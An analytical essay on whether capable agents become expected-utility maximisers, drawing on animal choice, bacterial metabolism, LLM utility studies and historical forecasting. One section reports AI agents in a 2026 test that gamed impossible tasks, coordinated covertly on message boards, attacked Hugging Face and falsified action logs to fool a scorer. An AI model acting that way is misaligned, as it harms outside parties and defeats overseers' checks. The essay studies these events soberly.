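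Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second at one of two keys. The first key gives a reward on average once in 30 pecks. The second loads a reward at a random time, on average a minute after the pigeon took the last one, and holds it until the pigeon next pecks there. The pigeon gets the most rewards by pecking mostly at the first key and checking the second now and then. If one peck in 20 goes to the second key, it gets about 165 rewards an hour. If it follows the matching law, it divides its pecks about evenly and gets about 119.

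Matching may be a very good rule in the wild, where food runs out in one place and builds up in another. If so, the pigeon inherited a rule that worked there but did not carry over to a new environment. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the Apollo programme. The pigeon shows that success in one environment doesn't require a simple structure that works everywhere. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since he could say that a more capable animal would notice the loss.

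The second reason is that the experimenter may be wrong about what is best. Suppose a small bird can take two seeds for certain or gamble on an even chance of four seeds or none. If it needs two seeds to survive the night, it should take the certain two. If it needs three, it will die unless it gambles and wins, so it should gamble. An experimenter who counted only seeds would see the bird's taste for risk change from one evening to the next, even though the bird was maximising its chance of survival each time.

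Even circular preferences might have such an explanation. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported that grey jays preferred one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube to two raisins at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 to three at 56. None of them preferred the one raisin to the three. In 2014 McNamara, Houston and Pete Trimmer showed mathematically that an animal maximising its rate of food intake can have circular preferences, because the food in front of it is a clue to what it will find next. Like the dinner guest's fear of looking greedy, this explanation has to be tested before it is applied to the jays. Otherwise it is only another adjustment of the outcomes to fit the choices.

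### A slime mould with three options

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons. It spreads towards food and away from light, which harms it. In experiments published in 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered moulds one patch of food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and another with 5 per cent in the light. The moulds went to each about equally often.

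Latty and Beekman then added a third patch, also in the dark, with only 1 per cent oatmeal. Few moulds went to it, as one would expect, since the other dark patch had more oatmeal. But about 80 per cent of the moulds now went to the 3 per cent patch and only about 20 per cent to the brightly lit one. A fixed value for each patch can't explain both this split and the earlier even one.

When the moulds chose between only two options at a time, their preferences formed a consistent ranking. An experimenter who tested only pairs would have concluded that the moulds fitted the theory.

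People show the same effect when a shop adds an inferior product to its shelves. Because the effect also appears in an organism without a brain, Latty and Beekman suggested that all living things may value options by comparison. This favours H2 over H1 as an account of evolved creatures, although an evolutionary defence is again possible. In the mould's natural habitat, for instance, a poor patch in the dark might have indicated that more food was nearby in the dark. Yudkowsky could also say that a slime mould is far from capable enough for his argument to apply. That is fair, but then he can't cite simple organisms as support when they turn out to be efficient.

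### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

In the discussion beneath the 2021 transcript, John Wentworth made the kind of prediction Ngo had been asking for. He said it should count as an advance prediction because he had seen no data on whether it held.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and other resources, and it can often turn one chemical into another and back again. Doing both at once would be wasteful. Wentworth generalised this by predicting that, at any given time, one can assign a value to each chemical in the cell so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He made an exception for reactions that happen by themselves, which a cell has few ways to stop.

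The simplest test is a pair of reactions involving ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. The first uses ATP to turn A into B, and the second turns B back into A. Running both achieves nothing except to use up ATP. Biologists call this a futile cycle. Write *v* for value, and count the value of ATP as what it is worth beyond its spent form. If the cell runs the first reaction, that reaction must not lose value, so

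*v*(A) + *v*(ATP) ≤ *v*(B).

If it also runs the second, then

*v*(B) ≤ *v*(A).

Together these give *v*(ATP) ≤ 0, so a cell that runs both reactions contradicts the prediction only if ATP must have a positive value. Wentworth didn't state this condition, though he surely had it in mind.

Without the condition, no cell could violate the prediction, because every chemical could be given a value of zero, and then no reaction would lose value. A less trivial choice is to make each chemical's value minus its free energy, the energy available to do work. Chemical reactions run in the direction that lowers free energy, so every reaction that runs would gain value. This is true in a bacterium, but also in a beaker of chemicals that no one would call an agent.

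With the condition, the prediction has content. Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, shows that suitable values exist exactly when no combination of the cell's running reactions adds up to burning ATP and nothing else. Microbiologists had data on this long before 2021.

### What microbiologists have measured

The data don't favour the simple version. In a 2007 review, the microbiologist James Russell reported that bacteria often produce a third or less of the growth that their energy use should allow. Ordinary upkeep explains only a small part of the gap, and he called the rest energy spilling. For example, *Streptococcus bovis*, which lives in the stomachs of cattle, uses ATP to pump protons out through its membrane, and they flow back in.

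The membrane appears to let more protons through when the cell has sugar to spare, so Wentworth can't easily attribute the return flow to leakage. A better reply is that a cell with more energy than it can use gains nothing from an extra molecule of ATP, so ATP may be worth zero to it. The prediction should hold for cells that are short of energy.

But *Escherichia coli* runs a futile cycle even when it is growing slowly on scarce glucose. One enzyme turns phosphoenolpyruvate into oxaloacetate, and another spends ATP turning it back. Researchers have detected both reactions running together by feeding the bacteria labelled carbon and tracing where it goes. Both reactions need enzymes, so the exception for spontaneous reactions doesn't apply. Researchers often suggest that running both lets the cell quickly reverse the net conversion when its food changes.

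Flux balance analysis, a method in biology, already produces values very like Wentworth's. It assumes that a cell runs its reactions at the rates that maximise something, usually growth, given the food available. It then calculates a shadow price for every chemical, which is how much more the cell could grow with one extra unit of it.

Suppose that a cell can turn one sugar into two ATP, and that one unit of growth takes one sugar and six ATP. Each unit of growth then takes four sugars, so a sugar is worth 1/4 of a unit of growth and an ATP 1/8. A less efficient reaction that turned one sugar into one ATP would lose 1/8, so the model would not use it. This is exactly Wentworth's pattern, but it follows from the model's assumption that the cell maximises growth, so the existence of these values is no evidence that real cells maximise anything.

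The shadow prices can still be compared with measurements that were not used to calculate them, as Ed Reznik, Pankaj Mehta and Daniel Segrè did in 2013. In yeast, the shadow prices were related to how much each chemical limited growth. In *E. coli*, chemicals that the model marked as limiting varied less after a sudden change in food than chemicals with a shadow price of zero. These results support the idea that something like value is at work in a cell, but they describe general tendencies and would hold even if the cell ran many futile cycles.

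Wentworth said his prediction amounts to the claim that organisms won't use resources in a way that is worse in one respect and better in none. The closest test is by Robert Schuetz and colleagues, who in 2012 compared measured reaction rates in nine species of bacteria with three goals: making the most ATP, making the most new cell material and keeping total chemical activity low. The bacteria came close to the point where a cell can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another, but they did not reach it. Schuetz and colleagues proposed that cells give up some efficiency so that they need less adjustment when conditions change.

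This is a good result for Wentworth, since the bacteria could have been far from that surface. But the choice of goals matters. In 2007 Schuetz and two colleagues tested 11 possible goals on *E. coli* and found that no single one predicted its behaviour in all conditions. Someone who can choose three goals, and allow for a fourth when the fit is imperfect, has quite a lot of room to adjust the theory to the data.

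Wentworth also sketched a prediction that an organism should value stored resources such as fat according to what they would be worth in each future environment, weighted by how likely that environment is. Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported something similar in bacteria in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose before it meets maltose, and lactose alone makes it start switching on genes for digesting maltose. When the researchers grew the bacteria for hundreds of generations on lactose with no maltose to follow, this response weakened. The bacteria behaved as if they expected maltose, but this expectation came from their ancestors' history, and an individual bacterium could not revise it.

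### When a failed prediction reveals a hidden function

Wentworth had already offered an explanation for results like the futile cycle: if a cell seems to waste energy, it is probably doing something useful that nobody has understood yet. Another commenter objected that this sounded like a way to keep the theory whatever happened. Wentworth answered that the explanation was itself a prediction, since by his own rule, searching for a use and finding none would count heavily against the theory.

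The fallback has worked at least twice. When *E. coli* grows fast, it ferments much of its sugar and excretes the energy-rich leftovers, even with enough oxygen to burn the sugar completely. In 2015, Markus Basan and colleagues explained this by a requirement that simpler models leave out. Burning sugar completely takes more protein than fermenting it, and a fast-growing cell needs its protein for growth. They checked this by measuring the protein, and their model also correctly predicted how the cells would respond to new disturbances.

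The other case is yeast. In 2014, Johan van Heerden and colleagues found that some yeast cells stop growing when glucose suddenly arrives, because the early steps of digesting it run ahead of the later ones. A brief futile cycle makes this less likely. In both cases, someone who assumed the waste had a purpose would have been right.

Biologists are good at thinking of purposes, so finding a function for an apparently wasteful cycle is only weak evidence for Wentworth's theory. Suppose they would find a plausible function 95 per cent of the time if the theory is true, and 80 per cent of the time if it is false and many cycles really are waste. Finding a function then favours the theory by only about 1.2 to 1. Finding none would count against it by four to one, but there is no rule for when to stop looking, so a defender need never admit that the search has failed.

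Biologists could apply a stricter standard by naming the function first, then removing the cycle and checking whether the cell does worse in the conditions where the function should matter. If this prediction succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the theory is true and 10 per cent when it is false, each success favours the theory by seven to one. The protein explanation comes close to this standard because it led to new predictions that could have failed. The suggestion that *E. coli* runs its futile cycle to stay flexible remains weaker until someone tests it in the same way.

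Natural selection could also explain even a long run of successes, because it removes waste that reduces fitness. Biologists who have never thought about expected utility also expect cells to be fairly efficient. Wentworth separated coherence from consequentialism and said that either could occur without much of the other. A bacterium has no plans and no picture of the future, so if its chemistry fits a set of values, it shows coherence without consequentialism, while the strong claim needs both in the same agent.

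## What tests and incidents involving AI systems show

Wentworth's bacteria could at most show coherence without planning. Language models, which learn by predicting human writing, can write out plans, and researchers can question the same model thousands of times and examine its internal activity. These models also resemble the system Yudkowsky made a prediction about in 2021, a large network trained until it solves many novel problems. He expected it to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and to allocate resources roughly according to the product of those weights.

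### What would count for and against the prediction

Some AI systems fit this description because engineers designed them to. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and many such programs use the Bellman equation:

V(*s*) = r(*s*) + max over *a* of Σ p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′).

One formula defines the value of a situation as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows the best available action. Programs that adjust their value estimates until the formula roughly holds have learnt to play Atari games. Commenters on the 2021 transcript suggested counting such successes in favour of expected utility theory, and Ngo said he would need to think much more about how far they supported Yudkowsky's use of it. The successes show that the mathematics is useful to engineers, but Yudkowsky's prediction was about networks whose designers had not built the formula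 into them.

Language models come closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The prediction would gain support if utilities estimated from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices, and if the model valued gambles at about their probability-weighted average. Both patterns should become stronger as models become more capable. The prediction would lose support if answers depended on trivial details of the question, or if models became more capable without these patterns becoming stronger. Yudkowsky expected only a rough fit and didn't say how rough a fit would count as a failure.

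The main rival hypothesis is that models imitate people. People prefer some things to others, so a model trained on their writing would probably rank outcomes too, whether or not capable minds in general do. An orderly ranking therefore does little to distinguish imitation from Yudkowsky's account. Cases where people depart from the theory, such as the Allais problem, are more useful. If more capable models stop making these human errors, simple imitation would not easily explain the change, although the models have also been trained on decision theory textbooks and could be imitating those. If they reproduce the errors more faithfully, the result would not support Yudkowsky's account.

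### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The largest test of this kind comes from the Center for AI Safety and two universities. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

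They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because a model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time. A fit like this means little if it describes only the data used to produce it, so they also checked how well the utilities predicted held-out comparisons. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the model.

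Preference cycles like the tea drinker's also became rarer. Random choices between every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sets formed one.

The results of the tests with gambles are closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the possible results. The gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This was also true when models had to work out the odds themselves, as with the result of an election, and there the correlation between exam score and gap was about −0.68. The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a better or worse ending with some probability. In larger models, the value given to a starting situation more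 closely matched the value of the endings it could lead to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so a flexible fit alone doesn't explain it.

Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. With many paintings to choose from, this is far better than chance, but the estimated utilities still don't explain many of the models' choices.

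These results favour H1 over the view that language models only repeat scattered opinions. They distinguish H1 less clearly from imitation, and one of them suggests imitation. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. A maximiser whose plans stay consistent over time discounts the future exponentially, by the same percentage each month. People tend to discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently. The larger the model, the better hyperbolic curves fitted its choices and the worse exponential curves did.

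Suppose an agent values a sum *n* months away at the sum divided by (1 + 0.1*n*). It takes $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, which it values at only $982. But it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because it values them at $470 and $455. A year later it will want to switch back to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it for both changes. Mazeika and colleagues concentrate on the weight that hyperbolic discounting gives to the distant future, but such discounting also means that the larger models were, on this measure, more like people and easier to exploit.

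Simple patterns in the models' internal activity also predicted the utilities, more accurately in larger models. But a signal that follows value may not produce the choice. In the monkey research, recordings alone could not show that it did, and Padoa-Schioppa's group had to stimulate the cells to make that case.

The contents of the utilities give mixed evidence for the later steps of the strong claim. Larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their preference for other kinds of power did not change with size. But larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. Mazeika and colleagues say that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes, and they changed one model's preferences with ordinary further training. Its agreement with a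 simulated assembly of citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of open questions on which it chose its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. A model can apparently take on new values and remain about as coherent as before, so measuring its coherence reveals little about what its values are.

### Letting the model say that it doesn't mind

The result that attracted most attention was a set of exchange rates between human lives. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings from that work do not replicate when models can also answer that they are indifferent.

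An invented example shows how a forced choice can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose that the utility of saving *N* lives is 0.1 × ln(*N*) + *b*, and that *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American ones, since 0.1 × ln(10) ≈ 0.23. But if the variances are 0.5 as before, a model choosing between one life of each kind would pick the Japanese life only 59 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is large because utility rises so slowly with the number of lives that a slight preference for Japan outweighs a factor of ten. If the model could answer "no preference", it might do so every time.

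The forced choice also hides the preferential gaps that matter to Thornley, because the egg owner in his example would still have to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have such gaps, and they use a model's decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. A better test would let the model answer that it has no preference, then improve one option slightly and ask again. If the model still has no preference, it has a preferential gap rather than being indifferent between the options.

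Khan and colleagues also measured how much the form of a question affects models' answers. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. They set randomness to its minimum, so chance should have played little part. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. Answers were also unstable when models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values.

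That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's values from a questionnaire, but it is less damaging to the general finding of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question in both orders, which cancels out any tendency to choose the first option. The comparison with countries doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because it measures how far nations differ, not how far the same people's answers would shift if someone reordered the options. Human answers to the Allais problem also depend on how the experimenter describes the options.

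However, an agent whose choices depend on wording can still have very orderly average preferences, just as Becker's random shoppers had an orderly demand for coffee. When it acts, the agent meets one wording at a time, and the strong claim is about what it does in each case.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still make little effort to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Tom Everitt and colleagues measured this effort in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). A model may fail because a task is too hard, so poor results alone can't show a lack of effort. The paper therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward the goal it has been given.

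Suppose a model has to pick the three heaviest of ten parcels using an unreliable scale. Separate tests show that it can weigh a parcel several times, take an average and sort a list. If it did all this, it would pick the right three 90 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. In practice it weighs each parcel once and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for making full use of its abilities, it scores (50 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.55. A weaker model that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would score 1 if that was the best its abilities allowed.

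Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness in models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that each require several abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts that urged them to try harder made only a moderate difference. This counts against the idea that any system able to solve hard problems already maximises the goal it is given. A defender of that idea could answer that the models were maximising something else, such as the chance of finishing quickly, but would then have to specify that goal before seeing the next result.

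*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of an agent's behaviour with readings of its internal activity. It compared the agent's actions with the best possible ones, then changed the agent's surroundings in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent coped with these changes, and also with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. A habit tied to particular surroundings would not have carried over so well. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract the agent. H2 would predict that an agent, like a person, pursues its goal in new situations but can be distracted by irrelevant things.

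### Systematic and scattered errors

If capable systems tend to become maximisers, one might expect their failures to become more consistent, because they would increasingly come from pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether this is happening. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes:

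error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment. They concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate this incoherence, and they expected future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

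This is some of the best evidence against a smooth progression from capability to coherence, partly because it covers long tasks, where Yudkowsky's argument should apply most strongly. But the measure concerns errors, and a system with a steady goal can still make scattered errors. A chess player who keeps losing to a stronger opponent may make a different mistake in each game while always wanting to win. There are many ways to fail at a hard problem, so even an ideal maximiser with limited foresight would have high error-incoherence on hard problems.

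Error-incoherence is also only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If an old model's error consists of 8 units of squared bias and 8 of variance, and a new model's consists of 0.1 and 0.9, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the new model is much more reliable. The fraction also doesn't measure whether the remaining bias is towards anything dangerous, which someone worried about a powerful AI would want to know.

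### The comparison with ape-language research

Many researchers look for more direct signs of hidden goals by placing a model in a situation where deception or sabotage would help it and reading what it writes. They are studying "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes.

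The apes learnt many signs, and their trainers reported striking combinations of them. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made, and that Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetition. The trainers' reports were accurate, but the trainers were fond of the apes and hoped to find language, and they had selected these examples from a great deal of other signing.

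Summerfield and colleagues see three similar faults in research on scheming: researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdote and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. The third resembles Ngo's complaint about expected utility. Without a theory that predicts when a schemer would and would not scheme, researchers can count deception as evidence of scheming and still suspect a well-behaved model of hiding it.

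The comparison has limits. Unlike Nim, many models produce a written record of their reasoning, though it may not accurately describe what determines their actions. A researcher can also run the same model a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. These differences make the faults easier to avoid, but only if researchers run these controlled tests. Whether Nim had language also made little practical difference, whereas a model that sabotages a company's computers does real damage. The damage is the same whether or not "scheming" is the right word for what the model did, so safety doesn't depend wholly on settling that question.

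### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August 2026.

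METR found that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had discovered how to produce passing answers without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from reading about the test that the scorer would check how they got their answers, so they spent the following days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped that Hugging Face held records that would help.

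They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the answers they already had would probably have passed. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought the information would be widely useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

METR avoided some of the faults of the ape studies by counting cases as well as quoting them. However, the 1,200 agents are not a fair sample of how the models behave, because they were a small fraction of those that OpenAI launched and most found the others while trying to cheat on an impossible task. Among the 533 that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, but they did not decide independently. They were reading the same messages, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work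 that originated with a single coordinating agent. One agent that judged the activity malicious stayed out of it.

### Three explanations of the same event

The first explanation is that the agents pursued a passing score and chose whatever means they predicted would achieve it. A second is that training had rewarded them for passing automatic tests, and they had learnt habits that work on such tests without having any wider aim. A third is that they were imitating people, since human writing contains many examples of teams that share tips, unite behind a project and persuade themselves to break rules. All three explanations make the broad event fairly likely, so the details are more useful for telling them apart. The table gives a rough judgment of what we would expect to see under each explanation.

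| What METR found | Pursuit of an outcome | Learned test-gaming | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work towards passing the test | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| An agent weighing a small gain against a larger risk | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Agents risking their own tasks to help others | Surprising, unless they valued others' success | Surprising, unless training rewarded it | Expected |
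| Interest in falsifying records of actions but not of reasoning | Surprising | Expected | No clear prediction |

The closest thing in the report to Yudkowsky's prediction is an agent weighing gain against risk. Shortly before submitting its work, the agent considered tampering further. It put the chance that this would help at under 5 per cent and the chance that it would ruin the task at perhaps more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. If passing is worth 1, the expected gain was less than 0.05 and the expected loss was around 0.2. The reasoning was rough, as Yudkowsky had said it would be, and a few lines earlier the agent had put the risk at more than 10 per cent. But people write out calculations like this too, and this is one example from a very large record.

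Some other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own tasks but might give the rest useful information. One wrote that a step was no use to itself but took it anyway for the sake of the shared pool. An agent that maximised its own score would not do this unless it had nothing to lose, and the agents recruiting volunteers did look for ones that had little budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them. Yudkowsky could also say that these agents valued the group's success, but that explanation needs its own test, like the dinner guest's embarrassment. Amodei's account of humanlike motivations explains the helpfulness more easily.

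At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in falsifying the log of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it, though only in small trials. Their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never human overseers. Yet they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which openly described the cheating and which a scorer with full access would also have seen. A careful planner would have worried about that. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't. It suggests, among other explanations, that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learnt that scorers don't look there. For someone who thinks this oversight is four times as likely under learned habits as under general planning, it is four-to-one evidence for learned habits.

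OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. This fits the learned-habits explanation well, since the agents may have been repeating something that had worked before. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he thinks systems come to pursue outcomes through training on hard problems. A habit of doing whatever raises the score begins to look like the pursuit of an outcome if it is flexible enough to include attacking an outside company.

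Whichever of these explanations is right, the attack gives some support to instrumental convergence. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems because they thought it held something useful, not because they were hostile to it. But their aim was narrow and short-lived. They knew they would stop running once they submitted their work, and some still prepared to submit it on time. An agent that valued its own survival would have had a reason to delay. Nothing METR reported shows that the agents sought control to serve a lasting goal, although METR did not investigate whether they would have done worse in other circumstances.

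The investigators also could not test the explanations against each other. METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal one, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not run it either. Much of the analysis also relied on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

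METR had called for deeper investigations in July, before this one began. According to The Decoder, METR had already recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents going against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results. For the worst incidents, it wants independent experts to be able to run the models and study the training data. With that access, researchers could make the comparisons that are missing here. They could give the same model the same opportunities with no score at stake. An agent that had only learnt to game tests should then stop seeking the resources, while one with lasting goals of its own should continue. Researchers could check whether training had rewarded cheating and message boards before they became common. They could also put an agent among others that refuse to cheat. An agent that imitates others should tend to follow the group, while one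 that persistently pursues a score should keep cheating alone.

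## How well past reasoning from general theories has predicted

Tests and incidents have not yet settled how today's AI systems choose, so forecasts about much more capable ones still depend heavily on general reasoning. Ngo and Yudkowsky both appeal to how well such reasoning has worked in the past. Ngo demands advance predictions because, he claims, people tend to overrate theories that match the data they already have. In reply, Yudkowsky pointed to political forecasters who do well without a clearly stated theory.

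### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting away from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used the drift to calculate the planet's position. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position.

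Even this success included a false assumption. Le Verrier started from a rule of thumb about how planets are spaced to estimate the planet's distance. His final orbit was on average about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while Neptune's is about 30 times as far. He was lucky that the two orbits ran close together during the decades that mattered.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun slowly shifts around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it moved 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him after questioning him, and astronomers named the planet Vulcan. Two experienced observers thought they saw it during an eclipse in 1878, but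 nobody could confirm any of the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra motion without another planet.

Le Verrier's derivation was sound in both cases. Mercury does have the extra motion, and enough matter in the right place would have caused it. But he wrongly assumed that unseen matter must be the cause, and therefore that Newton's law was exact so close to the Sun. Yudkowsky told Ngo that "good abstractions still apply, just with some messiness around them", and this was true of Newton's theory, which accounted for more than nine-tenths of the motion. Yet the conclusion people cared about was that there was another planet, and there wasn't one.

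Vulcan, a planet that astronomers wrongly predicted using Newton's theory, is also an awkward case for Ngo. The theory had an excellent record of advance predictions, but astronomers still went wrong when they relied on it where it hadn't been tested as precisely. Testing advance predictions, Ngo's remedy, did help eventually, because Vulcan was a definite prediction and decades of failed searches counted against it.

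### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from its heat. He assumed that it began as hot as molten rock and had been cooling ever since. Miners knew that the ground gets warmer with depth. In a solid ball that cools from the outside, this rise becomes gentler over time, so its present steepness shows how long the cooling has lasted:

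*t* = *T*² / (π × κ × *G*²).

Here *T* is how much hotter the rock initially was than the surface, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and *G* is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. Kelvin's figures were roughly 3,900 °C, 37 square metres a year and 0.0365 °C per metre, which give an age of about 98 million years. Because he was unsure of these figures, he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

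John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the fault in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it does through surface rock. In Kelvin's model, only about the outermost hundred kilometres have cooled much. A partly fluid interior can keep carrying heat up from far below, so the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for much longer.

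As a rough calculation, suppose the interior mixes so well that the whole Earth cools together. At the rate of heat loss that Kelvin's figures imply, its temperature falls by 3κ*G*/*R* a year, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6.37 million metres. That is about 0.64 °C every million years, so cooling by 1,000 °C would take about 1.6 billion years. Perry himself calculated that the Earth could be two or three billion years old.

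Kelvin's error came mostly from the assumption that Perry attacked. Many accounts instead blame radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and was not discovered until 1896. But England, Molnar and Richter (2007) argue in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* that adding this heat to Kelvin's model would have changed his answer very little.

Kelvin's range was too narrow because it covered his doubts about the numbers in the model but not about the model itself. He briefly conceded to Perry that the upper limit should perhaps have been 4,000 million years, then published the narrower range two years later. Yudkowsky might be making a similar mistake. When Ngo argued that another surprise in AI could undermine Yudkowsky's reasoning, Yudkowsky suggested that his warnings about possible "miracles" already allowed for this, and asked why anyone should expect the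 model to fail in that particular place.

Perry could have answered that question, because he had identified a particular premise and shown what would follow if it was false, which is what dxu wanted Ngo to do. But many geologists who could not fault Kelvin's physics also doubted his result, correctly, because rock layers and fossils seemed to need far more time. A conflict with evidence from another field can be a good reason for doubt even before anyone finds the mistake.

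### Experts with one big idea

Historians remember the Vulcan and Kelvin cases because the failures were dramatic, so we cannot infer from them how often such reasoning fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much larger sample for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he asked 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events. Many questions had three possible answers, such as that a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave more than 80,000 estimates.

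Events that forecasters considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not happen. The best human forecasters accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Simple rules that extended recent trends accounted for 25 to 30 per cent, and statistical models for 47 per cent.

Tetlock found that an expert's style of thinking mattered more to the accuracy of her forecasts than her politics or professional experience. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" try to explain as much as possible with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions between them. The probabilities foxes assigned to events were closer to how often those events happened. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because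 their knowledge helped them think of more reasons why the big idea was right.

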